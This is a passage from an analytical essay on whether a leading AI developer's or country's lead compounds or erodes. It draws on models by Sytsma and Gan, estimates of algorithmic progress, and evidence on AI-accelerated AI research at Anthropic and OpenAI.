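Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who co-wrote the *Rosetta Stone* study, suspected that two wasteful models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had produced the high figures, because a model trained with far more compute than it needed is easy to match with less. Scher removed both models and still got a median of 16-fold and an average of 44-fold, and Shah withdrew that objection. Shah still considered the estimate too high, partly because developers tune newer models to do well on tests, and partly because reasoning models shift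 some of the computation from training to use. But he agreed that threefold was too low, and his own forecast for the following year implied a fall of about 13-fold.

Epoch AI's overview gives a best guess of 10-fold for software progress in general, with an 80 per cent range from 2-fold to 50-fold. Researchers have not narrowed this range much since. *The Closing Window* (2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, gives a range from 3-fold to 60-fold.

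A follower short of chips may not get the full benefit of a new method. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), two innovations account for 88 per cent of the efficiency gains it measured, on a logarithmic scale. One was the move to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both help more as compute grows. In small experiments, the transformer was 6 times as efficient as the design it replaced, and with 30 times as much compute it was 26 times as efficient. If that pattern holds at the frontier, a new method helps the leader more than a follower with much less compute, and the waits in the table are too short. But the study extrapolates to about 100,000 times the compute used in its largest experiments.

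*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers found methods suited to large training runs because their budgets were growing, and that a developer with fixed compute might find ways to get more from small runs. Chinese developers have had a strong reason to look for such methods. In *America First Meets Safety First* (2025), Brundage and Werner think that American export controls unintentionally pushed DeepSeek and others to use their chips more efficiently, but that the controls have still slowed China's efforts to catch up overall.

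### Cheaper progress for the leader too

Falling costs don't necessarily shrink the lead. Pilz and colleagues distinguish an *access effect*, which lets more developers afford a given level of performance, from a *performance effect*, which lets each developer get more from the same budget. In their example, a large investor trains a model with some new capability first. A company with a moderate budget can do so later, and eventually an individual can too, but by then the large investor has moved on to capabilities that neither can afford.

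*Effective compute* is a developer's compute multiplied by the efficiency of its software. In the worked example, the follower has an eleventh of the leader's chips. If the cost of matching old models falls exactly as fast as the leader's software improves, the follower also stays at an eleventh of the leader's effective compute. If both rates rise equally, the follower is fewer months behind, but the leader improves more in each month.

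The capability gap shrinks only if the compute a follower needs to match the leader's existing capabilities falls faster than the leader's software improves. This is plausible because a follower can learn from the leader's models, while the leader has nobody ahead of it to learn from. Suppose that each year the compute needed to catch up falls by a factor of 20, the leader's software becomes 3 times as efficient, and compute grows fourfold on both sides. A follower with an eleventh of the leader's chips then trails by between six and seven months, and by about fourfold in effective compute. If the leader's software improves tenfold a year instead, the gap in effective compute is between sevenfold and eightfold. In both cases the lead shrinks to that level and stays there as long as the ratio of compute between the two stays the same.

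The lead could disappear if performance reached a ceiling. Software for reading handwritten digits has been over 99 per cent accurate since the early 2000s, so a developer with a larger budget gains almost nothing from further improvement. Many commercial uses of AI may reach a similar point. A ceiling seems less likely in contests between opponents, where Pilz and colleagues think even a small advantage can bring large rewards. A leader could therefore lose its advantage in office software while keeping an important one in cyber conflict.

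Brundage and Werner add that compute has diminishing returns, since a tenfold increase improves performance much less than tenfold. They conclude that China will inevitably develop very powerful AI, because it has the engineers and Washington cannot keep it short of chips forever. They accept that Chinese systems may remain behind American ones, so they mainly argue that the United States will not be the only country with advanced AI.

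### Self-improvement that helps the follower

The researcher Parker Whitfill used the main argument for compounding to argue that a lead erodes. Suppose OpenAI trains GPT-6, which trains GPT-7, which trains GPT-8. A follower with access to GPT-8 could use it to train GPT-9. The follower would then have the most capable model in the world, and would have spent far less on research than OpenAI because it didn't have to develop GPT-7 or GPT-8.

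In most models of self-improvement, each developer relies on its own AI systems to do research. If the leader sells access to its best system, its rivals can use that system for their research too. The leader would still have more chips to run it on, as well as code, training data and records of old experiments that customers never see. To build a successor, a follower would have to reconstruct enough of this hidden material and pay for the final training run. Access to the leader's system would therefore save the follower much work, but it would probably not put the follower ahead unless it had nearly as much compute as the leader.

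Whitfill doubted that OpenAI could stop competitors from using its models in this way, legally or technically. Others replied that it could keep its best model for internal use and release only weaker general systems, narrow systems that do one thing very well, or products the best model had helped make. It could also ration use, which might work well if AI research takes a lot of computing, since a rival would need far more of the model's time than an ordinary customer.

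These measures cost the leader revenue, which it needs to buy the next generation of chips. Delaying release would cost less but also give less protection. If the leader sells each model six months after finishing it, a follower can always use AI researchers about six months behind the leader's own. That lag could be a large handicap if research is accelerating quickly, but the follower would no longer depend only on its own models. One person who replied to Whitfill also thought it likely that someone would steal the model weights, which limits on customers would not prevent.

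### The durable lead assumption

Some officials and companies argue that governments should avoid or remove AI safety rules to win the race. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, replies that this makes sense only if a burst of speed can produce a gap that rivals cannot quickly close. He calls this the *durable lead assumption* and attacks it because of the policy it supports. Supporters of the assumption expect rivals to struggle to pay for data centres that cost billions of dollars, and expect export controls to keep rivals from getting the best chips. They also expect customers to stay with a model built into the software they already use.

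Abiri points out that Chinese models moved closer to American ones on public tests even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure. The United States also attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion. In the worked example, if followers benefit from the leader's progress, a tenfold advantage in compute sustains a lead of some months, and any longer lead shrinks towards that length. This could explain why the gap narrowed despite the American advantage.

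Abiri argues that know-how spreads through openly released models and through people, and his argument about people is stronger. Developers released about two-thirds of new foundation models (large general-purpose ones) openly in 2023, but that figure includes many models far behind the frontier. In 2022, 47 per cent of top AI researchers had studied in China as undergraduates, and AI specialists change jobs often. They can use their general skills in the next job even if a confidentiality agreement stops them from taking documents.

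He also cites a study of 30 semiconductor companies, which found that those affected by export controls increased their research spending and patenting. This is weak evidence of whether Chinese AI developers can get enough chips, which the controls are meant to prevent.

Drexel (2026), in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, also thinks a lasting American lead is unlikely. He describes China as an aggressive fast follower whose developers trail by months "at a fraction of the cost". He thinks dominance would require a breakthrough that the leader could defend, and he sees little sign of one. Leads among American companies have been short as well. In late 2025, the ten best models on the scale that Ho and colleagues constructed came from several companies and were within about 0.2 points of one another. The frontier was rising by 0.55 points a year, so they were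 roughly four months apart.

All this evidence comes from years when people did most of the research, so it cannot show what happens once AI systems take over that work. Even a short lead could do harm. Abiri accepts that giving up safety rules might be rational if a single year of superiority brought decisive benefits, but he argues that racing without safeguards would make the country less secure even in that year. That argument is separate from the one about how long a lead lasts.

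### What kind of technology AI resembles

There is some historical evidence that leads erode. Britain industrialised first, but the United States and Germany had caught up in much of industry by the early twentieth century. Drexel cites the atomic bomb, which many of its developers expected to give the United States a lasting advantage. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years after the United States did. But Britain's lead lasted for decades and helped to sustain an empire, and four years would be a very long lead in AI.

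Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that military technology has become harder to imitate as it has grown more complex. Before the First World War, Germany needed only a few years to build battleships comparable to Britain's. China has had much more trouble matching the American F-22 stealth fighter, despite extensive espionage. A modern fighter has so many interacting parts that much of the knowledge needed to build one lies in the experience of the organisations involved, which a spy cannot get by stealing the plans.

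An AI model is much easier to copy than a fighter jet, because a thief can run stolen weights without understanding how the developer produced them. Followers can also test an idea in software faster than they can test an aircraft engine. Building the next model is harder. Pilz and colleagues note that training across very large numbers of chips is a difficult engineering task that requires talented researchers. But newcomers seem able to acquire this skill. Graylin told the Council on Foreign Relations that nobody on DeepSeek's core team had studied or worked in the United States.

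Advanced chips and the machines that make them fit Gilli and Gilli's description much better. They require very precise manufacturing, specialised suppliers and years of experience. Frontier AI therefore seems to combine software followers can imitate quickly with hardware they cannot. This would tend to produce a short but persistent lag, which would close only if the follower learned to make enough good chips or got them another way. Graylin believes this has started. He says a Chinese food-delivery company trained a large model entirely on 50,000 Huawei chips and came within a few months of the American frontier.

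### Adoption instead of invention

A lead could also last but matter less than its owner hoped. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes the historical case for this in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He studies general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which raise productivity only after many industries have adopted them. He argues that the countries that gained most from past industrial revolutions were those that spread such technologies widely, helped by a broad supply of trained engineers, and not always those that made the most important inventions. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemistry, but the United States rose further by adopting new machinery across its economy.

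Graylin thinks Chinese policy follows a similar logic. Under its AI Plus plan, the government gives companies in manufacturing, health care, education and other fields incentives to adopt AI. He says the aim is to put good enough AI into as much of industry as possible, and that only one or two Chinese developers share the American preoccupation with reaching human-level AI first. Drexel also sees an advantage abroad, where China's cheap models and experience with the needs of developing countries help it win customers.

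One objection is that better models are also easier to adopt. A system that makes too many mistakes to work unsupervised may save a company little, while a slightly better one may be able to do the whole job. Pilz and colleagues expect the leader to have such a capability almost to itself at first. It can use that time to build its models into products that customers find hard to leave, and so keep its market after rivals match its performance. But a customer has little reason to pay for the best model if a cheaper one already meets its needs. Which effect is larger probably varies between industries and may change as models improve.

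Ding's argument also applies better to economic power than to cyber attack or AI research. An economy takes years to reorganise around a new technology, but an intelligence agency could use a new hacking tool, and a developer could use AI to speed up its own research, without waiting for anyone else to adopt the technology. A government that accepts Ding's account could therefore expect the frontier lead to persist but bring the leader only a modest share of the economic benefits. It would then have less reason to make concessions over that lead, unless it feared that the leader would use it for cyber attack or to build the next generation of AI.

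## The view that a lead can do either, and two models of it

The arguments for compounding and for erosion describe processes that can run at the same time. A developer's systems may speed up its own research while followers copy the results. On a third view, the lead grows or shrinks depending on which process is stronger, so a government has to judge their relative strength before it can forecast the lead's direction.

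Sullivan and Feldman (2026) apply this view to American strategy in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, which first appeared in *Foreign Affairs*. Jake Sullivan was US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman built AI systems for the government. They ask whether AI will reach superintelligence or level off, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is racing for the frontier. Two possible answers to each question give eight possible worlds.

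Sullivan and Feldman leave the question about copying open and treat a lead that nobody can ever close as the extreme case of difficult copying. They advise Washington to plan for the world it thinks most likely, hedge against the worst ones, and have its intelligence agencies track how quickly rivals reproduce new capabilities.

If superintelligence is possible, China is racing and copying is hard, Sullivan and Feldman expect an agreement on mutual restraint to be fragile, because each side could gain so much by breaking it. If copying is easy, dangerous systems may also reach rogue states and terrorists, and awareness of that danger could make a deal more viable. In the example with 100 units to divide, a shared forecast only moved the bargaining range. Their argument implies that a shared expectation of easy copying could also widen it, since both sides would lose more by failing to agree.

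A leader might pull ahead even if rivals copy it quickly. Dividing cases by whether copying is easy or hard leaves out this possibility. Two mathematical models from 2026 help explain when it would happen.

### Four gaps between two economies

Tobias Sytsma's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), written for the American research organisation RAND, models a leading and a following economy during the transition to artificial general intelligence. Sytsma wanted to know when a temporary lead becomes a *decisive economic advantage*, meaning that it keeps reinforcing itself until the follower can no longer restore the balance in time to matter.

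The model has four gaps between the leader and the follower. The technology gap *x* compares the quality of their AI systems, the deployment gap *z* compares how much work each economy gets from AI, and the hardware gap *h* compares the chips, data centres and power available to run it. The capital gap covers other productive assets, such as factories. Each gap is the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's, so 0 means the levels are equal, 0.7 means the leader's level is about twice the follower's, and 4.6 means it is a hundred times the follower's.

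The leader starts with a head start that fades. After that, the first three gaps change each year by these amounts:

technology gap: λ<sub>x</sub>*x* + β*z*

deployment gap: ρ*x* + λ<sub>z</sub>*z*

hardware gap: μ*y* + λ<sub>h</sub>*h*

The coefficient β represents learning from deployment, since the side that runs more AI gathers more data and experience to improve it with. The coefficient ρ is the rate at which better technology makes further deployment worthwhile. The income gap is *y*, and μ is the rate at which extra income turns into extra hardware.

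Each λ describes how a gap changes when nothing else affects it. A value of −0.2 means the gap shrinks by about a fifth a year, and a positive value means it grows. Sytsma assumes the deployment and hardware gaps always shrink by themselves. He lets the technology gap shrink or grow, because followers may learn from the leader, but AI may also speed up the leader's research.

Hardware becomes a constraint if the leader's advantage in deployment outgrows its advantage in hardware. Learning then depends on *h* instead of *z*, because a developer learns only from systems it can run. There are four cases, depending on whether hardware is a constraint and whether investors respond quickly or slowly when AI makes an economy more productive.

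| | Hardware is abundant | Hardware is short |
|---|---|---|
| Capital adjusts quickly | The lead grows if technology reinforces itself or the loop between learning and deployment is strong enough | The lead grows if technology reinforces itself or the leader reinvests enough in hardware |
| Capital adjusts slowly | The same condition applies, but the income gap opens later | The same loop operates, with further delays while capital builds up |

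An economy can move from one column to the other as its hardware needs change. Slow investment delays the effect of a lead on income, but it cannot turn a growing technology lead into a shrinking one when hardware is abundant.

### Growth without self-improvement

A lead can grow in this model even if AI never speeds up AI research. Suppose that hardware is abundant and that both the technology gap and the deployment gap shrink when left alone. A technology gap of 1 can sustain a deployment gap of ρ/|λ<sub>z</sub>|, the level at which new deployment just makes up for the decay. By the same reasoning, that deployment gap can sustain a technology gap of βρ/(λ<sub>x</sub>λ<sub>z</sub>). If the result is greater than 1, each trip round the loop enlarges the lead. The condition for growth is therefore:

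βρ > λ<sub>x</sub>λ<sub>z</sub>

The rate at which learning from deployment improves quality, multiplied by the rate at which quality increases deployment, has to exceed the product of the two decay rates. Sytsma calls this loop between deployment and quality the *development flywheel*.

When hardware is short, a second loop can take over. AI raises the leader's income, the leader spends some of the money on hardware, and the hardware lets it run more AI and learn more. If capital adjusts quickly, the lead grows when:

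βμ > λ<sub>x</sub>(λ<sub>h</sub> + μ)

In Sytsma's illustrative "stable gap" case, whether the lead grows depends on how scarce hardware is. All three gaps shrink by 15 per cent a year, β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4 and μ is 0.05. With abundant hardware, the lead grows, because 0.08 is greater than 0.0225. With scarce hardware, the corresponding figures are 0.010 and 0.015, so the lead fades. The shortage protects the follower only while μ stays below about 0.064. Above that, the leader builds hardware fast enough for the lead to grow again.

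Sytsma matches μ to the share of national income that a country puts into additional AI infrastructure each year. His range runs from 0.3 per cent, roughly what the world was spending on cloud infrastructure in late 2025, to 10 per cent, which he compares to wartime mobilisation. Reinvestment could make a lead grow without self-improvement, but at the decay rates in the example the leader would have to spend more than 6 per cent, far above the bottom of the range.

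The model also separates a lead in AI systems from a lead in the economy. Sytsma argues in his own summary, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, that DeepSeek narrowed the capability gap through efficiency without narrowing the infrastructure gap. A follower could match the leader's best model and still have far less hardware to run it on.

### The simulated outcomes

Most of these coefficients are unknown, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader's head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and capital adjusted either quickly or slowly.

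The lead eventually faded in 20 to 24 per cent of runs, depending on these settings. By year 20, the leader's income was at least 100 times the follower's in 39 per cent of runs with a three-month head start and slow capital, and in 62 per cent of runs with a two-year head start and fast capital. A longer head start made large gaps more common but hardly changed how often the lead faded.

Sytsma chose the threshold of a hundredfold gap as an example of extreme dominance. To reach it in 20 years from an equal start, the leader's economy would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's. If the leader then put a tenth of its income into AI hardware, it would spend as much in one year as the follower's whole economy produced in ten.

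In the remaining runs, the lead was growing but had not reached that threshold. The gap was usually modest, with the leader on average only about 30 per cent richer after 20 years. It would therefore be misleading to count every run in which the lead did not fade as dominance.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96 per cent) had self-reinforcing technology. Reinvestment in hardware accounted for 80 of the other 82, and the development flywheel for 2. The median time to reach that gap was about 10 years with self-reinforcing technology and about 14.5 years without it.

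Hardware shortages make the flywheel rare. If the coefficients are drawn from Sytsma's ranges, its condition holds in about 86 per cent of the cases in which the technology gap shrinks by itself. But a leader that deploys AI so quickly soon runs short of hardware, and the outcome then depends on reinvestment. A leader with a reliable surplus of chips and power would be more likely to see its lead grow than the two flywheel runs suggest.

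### What the shares depend on

These shares depend on the range of values Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. Sytsma draws λ<sub>x</sub>, the technology gap's effect on itself, evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so 62.5 per cent of the draws are positive. The lead grows in every run with a positive λ<sub>x</sub>, because the other coefficients never offset it.

The published counts can be used to isolate the effect of this choice. About 2,500 runs should have had a positive λ<sub>x</sub>, and 78 per cent of them reached a hundredfold gap, compared with 5 to 6 per cent of the roughly 1,500 others. An analyst who accepted the rest of the model but put the chance of self-reinforcing technology at one in five would expect about 20 per cent of runs to reach a hundredfold gap, rather than the 51 per cent that did in the simulations.

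The upper limit of 0.50 comes from a short calculation. AI software currently improves at a rate equivalent to doubling the available compute every six months, or about 1.4 a year on a logarithmic scale. Sytsma takes from work on software-driven intelligence explosions an estimate that automated research would make this progress three to six times as fast, and he uses a factor of four. He then assumes that half of software progress matters for the quality of technology across the economy, and that a quarter of the leader's speed-up survives as an advantage once followers have imitated what they can:

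0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.53

The quarter is the quantity that people who expect a lead to compound and people who expect it to erode disagree about. Sytsma cites evidence that algorithms account for 40 to 60 per cent of improvements at the frontier, which supports the half but is not evidence about the quarter. The table repeats the calculation with other values and keeps −0.30 as the lower limit.

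| Share of the speed-up that survives diffusion | Upper limit of λ<sub>x</sub> | Draws that are positive |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.11 | 26% |
| 10% | 0.21 | 41% |
| 25% (Sytsma's value) | 0.53, rounded to 0.50 | 62.5% |
| 50% | 1.05 | 78% |
| 100% | 2.10 | 88% |

At most about a quarter of runs should reach a hundredfold gap if only 5 per cent of the speed-up survives, and at most about 35 per cent if 10 per cent survives. Those figures assume that positive draws lead to a hundredfold gap as often as they did in the simulations, which is generous because the draws would be smaller. The upper limit also depends on the assumed speed-up. If a quarter survives, the limit is 0.35 for a threefold speed-up and 0.88 for a sixfold one.

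How the limit enters the model is also a problem. In the calculation, a leader with automated research pulls away at about 1.7-fold a year. But λ<sub>x</sub> multiplies the existing gap, so in the model the leader pulls away faster as it gets further ahead. The calculation and the model agree only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. When it is 20 times as good, a λ<sub>x</sub> of 0.50 widens the gap almost three times as fast as the calculation supports.

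Sytsma reports that the shares hardly change if he alters capital's share of income, the depreciation rate or the hundredfold threshold. None of these checks varies the range of λ<sub>x</sub>, which matters much more. He also points out that if followers tried harder to catch up as the gap widened, gaps that would otherwise grow without limit would converge to a very large but finite size.

Another limit is that in every run, one side starts level or ahead in all three of technology, deployment and hardware. The United States could instead lead in technology while China led in deployment, and Sytsma thinks that China's ability to deploy AI widely might give it an advantage that doesn't depend on having the best models. The equations allow for a split lead. With abundant hardware and the coefficients of the stable gap, American technology could start 65 per cent better and the loop would still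 eventually put China ahead in both technology and deployment, if China's lead in deployment were more than about twofold.

The model covers income, and Sytsma states that an economic advantage does not necessarily bring military dominance. It leaves out alliances and other countries, and assumes that AI can completely replace human labour and that both sides can deploy their systems safely. It is most useful for identifying what would make a lead grow, and much less useful for estimating how likely that growth is.

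### Acting after the gap has opened

Sytsma also tested whether a follower could still prevent a hundredfold gap once the leader was five times as rich. In *full-stack denial*, the follower slows the leader's research and restricts its access to hardware. In *ecosystem containment*, the follower limits the spread of the leader's systems in other countries through standards, procurement rules and similar measures.

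| Policy | Strength | Hundredfold gap avoided, with self-reinforcing technology | Hundredfold gap avoided, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3% | 30% |
| Full-stack denial | Medium | 6% | 68% |
| Full-stack denial | Strong | 12% | 93% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 10% |
| Ecosystem containment | Medium | 0.6% | 15% |
| Ecosystem containment | Strong | 0.8% | 19% |

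When strong denial failed to prevent the gap, it delayed the gap by an average of 1.3 years with self-reinforcing technology and 6.9 years without it. The difference is partly due to how Sytsma defined the policy, which lowers λ<sub>x</sub> by only 0.06. Only about an eighth of the positive draws of λ<sub>x</sub> are small enough to become negative as a result. A policy that did more to stop the leader from using AI in its own research would presumably work better. The results without self-reinforcing technology come from only about 80 runs.

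Sytsma concludes that the timing of a policy may matter more than its strength. That conclusion fits the runs with self-reinforcing technology, where strong denial prevented a hundredfold gap about 25 per cent of the time if the follower acted early, and much less often if it waited. It fits the other runs less well, because strong denial worked about equally well across the earlier starting points in those runs, and at a fivefold gap it succeeded three times as often as weak denial.

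If a follower expects the lead to compound and can slow the leader down, these results give it another reason to hurry. Controls on advanced chips are an obvious way to do this, but in the actual rivalry the leader, the United States, uses them against China.

### A follower that learns from the leader

Gan gives diffusion a much more direct role. His scale of capability runs from 0, for AI that automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, for AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The follower's progress each month is:

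its own research + δ × the capability gap

Its own research speeds up as its compute grows and its systems improve. Diffusion closes a fraction δ of the gap each month, which Gan sets at 10.6 per cent. The leader starts at 0 and the follower starts six months behind, at −0.058.

In the first month, the leader advances by about 0.0123. The follower gains about 0.0014 from its own research and 0.0062 from diffusion, or 0.0076 altogether. Diffusion supplies 81 per cent of the follower's progress, yet the capability gap widens by about 0.0047, or 8 per cent of its initial size. The lag does not change at first, because the follower advances exactly as fast as the leader did six months earlier.

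The next table carries the same equations forward, with both sides racing at full speed.

| Month | Leader's capability | Follower's capability | Capability gap | Calendar lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | −0.06 | 0.06 | 6.0 months |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 5.9 months |
| 12 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 5.7 months |
| 18 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 4.9 months |

Over 18 months, the gap in capability grows elevenfold while the lag in months shrinks by almost a fifth. An American official who measured the gap in capability could correctly conclude that the lead was compounding, while a Chinese official who measured the lag in months could correctly conclude that it was eroding. Without diffusion, the follower would still be below 0 at month 18, about 19 months behind.

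Diffusion fades as the gap closes, so this follower would need 12 months to catch up with a halted leader, while one with the leader's compute would need 4.4 months. For a given lag, someone who thinks the follower mostly imitates should therefore worry less about pausing than someone who thinks it mostly does its own research.

This doesn't mean that a leader benefits from leaks. In Gan's model, halving the rate of diffusion adds 2.9 months to the catch-up time, and cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter adds 1.5 months.

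Gan's main case also assumes a rather weak follower. At the same date and level of capability, the follower's own research runs at 13 per cent of the leader's speed, which the leader could reach with 1.7 per cent of its compute. Anthropic's ratio of 11 to 1 would give the follower about 9 per cent of the leader's compute and, with the diminishing returns Gan assumes, about 30 per cent of the leader's research speed. In the case Gan reports that is closest to this, the follower's speed is 27 per cent of the leader's, and it catches up with a halted leader in 9.1 months.

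### How long a pause could hold

Gan uses this follower to work out how long the two states could keep to a mutual pause in development. Either state could secretly resume work, and both pay for monitoring to detect it. In the main example, each state gets 2.5 units if both keep the pause and 1.0 if both race. If one breaks the pause without being caught in time, it gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6.

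A country therefore gains 0.7 if it cheats successfully and loses 1.5 if the other side finds out and restarts. A 32 per cent chance of discovery is enough to make cheating unprofitable. But discovery has to come before the follower catches up, so a shorter catch-up time requires more intensive monitoring. Neither country will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 units it gains from cooperation. At the cost Gan assumes, that sum buys enough monitoring only if catching up takes at least 6.9 months.

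The follower's catch-up time shrinks as compute grows during the pause, reaching 6.9 months at month 18.9. Until then, both governments can prefer to stay in the agreement, although they could still race if each expects the other to cheat. After that, the burden of adequate monitoring would outweigh the benefits of cooperation for them.

If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation can last until month 31.8. The model stops there because, from then on, the planned 36-month pause would end before a cheating follower could catch up. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement cannot begin.

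Other assumptions also change when cooperation ends. If a government needs two months to restart its programme after discovering a violation, cooperation lasts only until month 10.9. If the agreement also commits the follower to as much safety research as the leader, cooperation becomes more valuable and can last until month 25.5. With the stronger follower, whose own research runs at 27 per cent of the leader's speed, it lasts until month 8.0.

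A higher risk of catastrophe can make a pause harder to enforce. Gan's main example gives a race a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe, but the scenario he bases the technology on implies 80 per cent. At 80 per cent, a leader that discovered cheating would at first do better to keep waiting than to join the race. Its threat to restart would not be credible, so monitoring could not deter the follower. Safety research during the pause gradually makes racing less dangerous, and the agreement works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

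Even when the chance of discovery is just high enough to make cheating unprofitable, a government that cheats anyway succeeds 68 per cent of the time, so deterrence in this model falls well short of security. The model also treats being overtaken during the pause as a strategic defeat. In Gan's main case, a leader that waited out the full 36 months would be overtaken but would still reach the end of the capability scale first. The result therefore applies to governments that fear even a temporary loss of the lead.

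Gan describes the calibration, including the monitoring costs, as illustrative. The finding that growing compute shortens the time to respond doesn't depend on the exact values, but the 18.9-month figure does, so negotiators should not treat it as an estimate of how long a treaty would last.

### How fast the gap closes

The two models differ greatly in how quickly a technology gap shrinks by itself. At the fastest rate Sytsma considers, 0.30 a year, a gap takes 2.3 years to halve. Diffusion in Gan's model would halve it in about six and a half months if the leader made no progress and the follower did no research.

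Gan's rate of diffusion is about 1.3 a year, more than four times Sytsma's maximum. The comparison is rough, because the models measure technology on different scales and Sytsma's rate combines diffusion with any self-reinforcement. If Sytsma had drawn λ<sub>x</sub> between −1.3 and 0.50, only 28 per cent of the draws would have been positive.

Sytsma started from the standard assumption in economics that research loses about 15 per cent of its value each year, and Gan worked backwards from the AI Futures Project's judgements, so neither rate comes from measuring how AI spreads. Gan's race also shows that even fast diffusion may not shrink the capability gap if the leader is accelerating. Two governments could accept the same equations and still forecast opposite outcomes if one expected followers to take years to absorb the leader's advances and the other expected them to take months.

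## How far AI speeds up AI research, and for whom

Sytsma's and Gan's models both depend on how much AI speeds up AI research. To forecast the lead, a government has to judge both whether this feedback is strong enough to make progress accelerate and whether the leader gains more from it than the follower. If every developer could use AI equally well for research, progress might become very fast while the follower stayed roughly as many months behind as before.

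### How much of the work AI does

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. Its R&D Automation Index grades research and development (R&D) work from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved. At AL4, AI "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI R&D in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It led or collaborated on more than 90 per cent, and none of the work reached AL5.

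Anthropic built the index by having its own models rate Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-produced work, and that developers have no standard method for such measurements.

The index also measures who does the work, not how quickly it gets done. If Claude finished its 26 per cent instantly and everything else took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. Help with the remaining tasks would increase that speedup, but the slowest step would still limit it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that human review of code had become the constraint at Anthropic because Claude was writing so much of it.

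### From faster researchers to faster progress

Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) concludes from this that, if each line of code is as good and as concise as before, coding agents alone have more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. Some of his colleagues at METR, an organisation that tests the capabilities of AI systems, disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion.

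Surveys give a similarly wide range. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites one in which technical workers estimated that AI raised their productivity 1.4-fold to 2-fold, and another in which Anthropic staff estimated a gain of about fourfold. People may be poor judges of their own productivity gains. A 2025 experiment found that AI made experienced software developers less productive. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, it gave little weight to the company's staff survey, partly because of the small sample and the way Anthropic had framed the questions.

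Even an accurate figure for how much AI raises researchers' output would overstate its effect on AI progress, because research also needs chips. Economists often assume that if a company spends efficiently, an input's share of spending shows how strongly output responds to that input. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of training a model. With that share, doubling researchers' output would raise total research effort by about 26 per cent, and a fourfold gain would raise it by about 59 per cent. Anthropic's staff could therefore be right about their fourfold gain even though the company reported finding no sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5.

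Tests of research ability show rapid but uneven improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, in which a model must reproduce a published paper's results using its code and data. Models succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and scored nearly the maximum 15 months later. On problems with a clear score to optimise, models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours, but they still fail most complex debugging problems.

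In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which can, under human direction, do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In July it had reported that coding agents' share of its research compute had grown a hundredfold in six months, though it probably still spent little on the agents compared with staff and experiments.

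The newest outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave METR extensive access to internal data. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated R&D.

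Outsiders cannot check that judgement. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Even people who saw the evidence were unsure how to interpret it. An American official who wanted to convince Beijing that research was accelerating would need the evidence that Anthropic withheld from its competitors. Fearon described the same difficulty with Japan's 1904 war plans.

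### Whether the loop can sustain itself

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* defines self-sustaining acceleration as progress that keeps getting faster without any growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. Under the paper's assumptions, this happens when:

return to research × extra research effort from better models × extra capability from better software > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. The paper puts both at roughly threefold a year, so the return is 1. It measures capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and puts the response of capability to software at 6.5. The remaining term therefore has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that a model scoring one point higher has to increase research effort by at least 15 per cent.

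Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. If AI had no effect on productivity when the earlier model was released and had quadrupled it by the time of the later one, productivity rose by an average of 9 per cent a point. The paper concludes that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger.

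This result depends heavily on the threefold estimate of software progress, and several other estimates are higher. If software efficiency grows sixfold a year and research inputs still grow threefold, the threshold falls to 9.4 per cent. With tenfold growth it falls to 7.3 per cent, and the 9 per cent gain would be enough. But that gain is for researchers, and it is based on a survey answer that is probably too high. If researchers account for only a third of research effort, the gain in total effort is about 3 per cent a point, well below all of these thresholds.

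"Not yet" therefore seems right for the period as a whole, but the average may hide a steep recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight points, researchers' output rose by about 19 per cent with each of those points.

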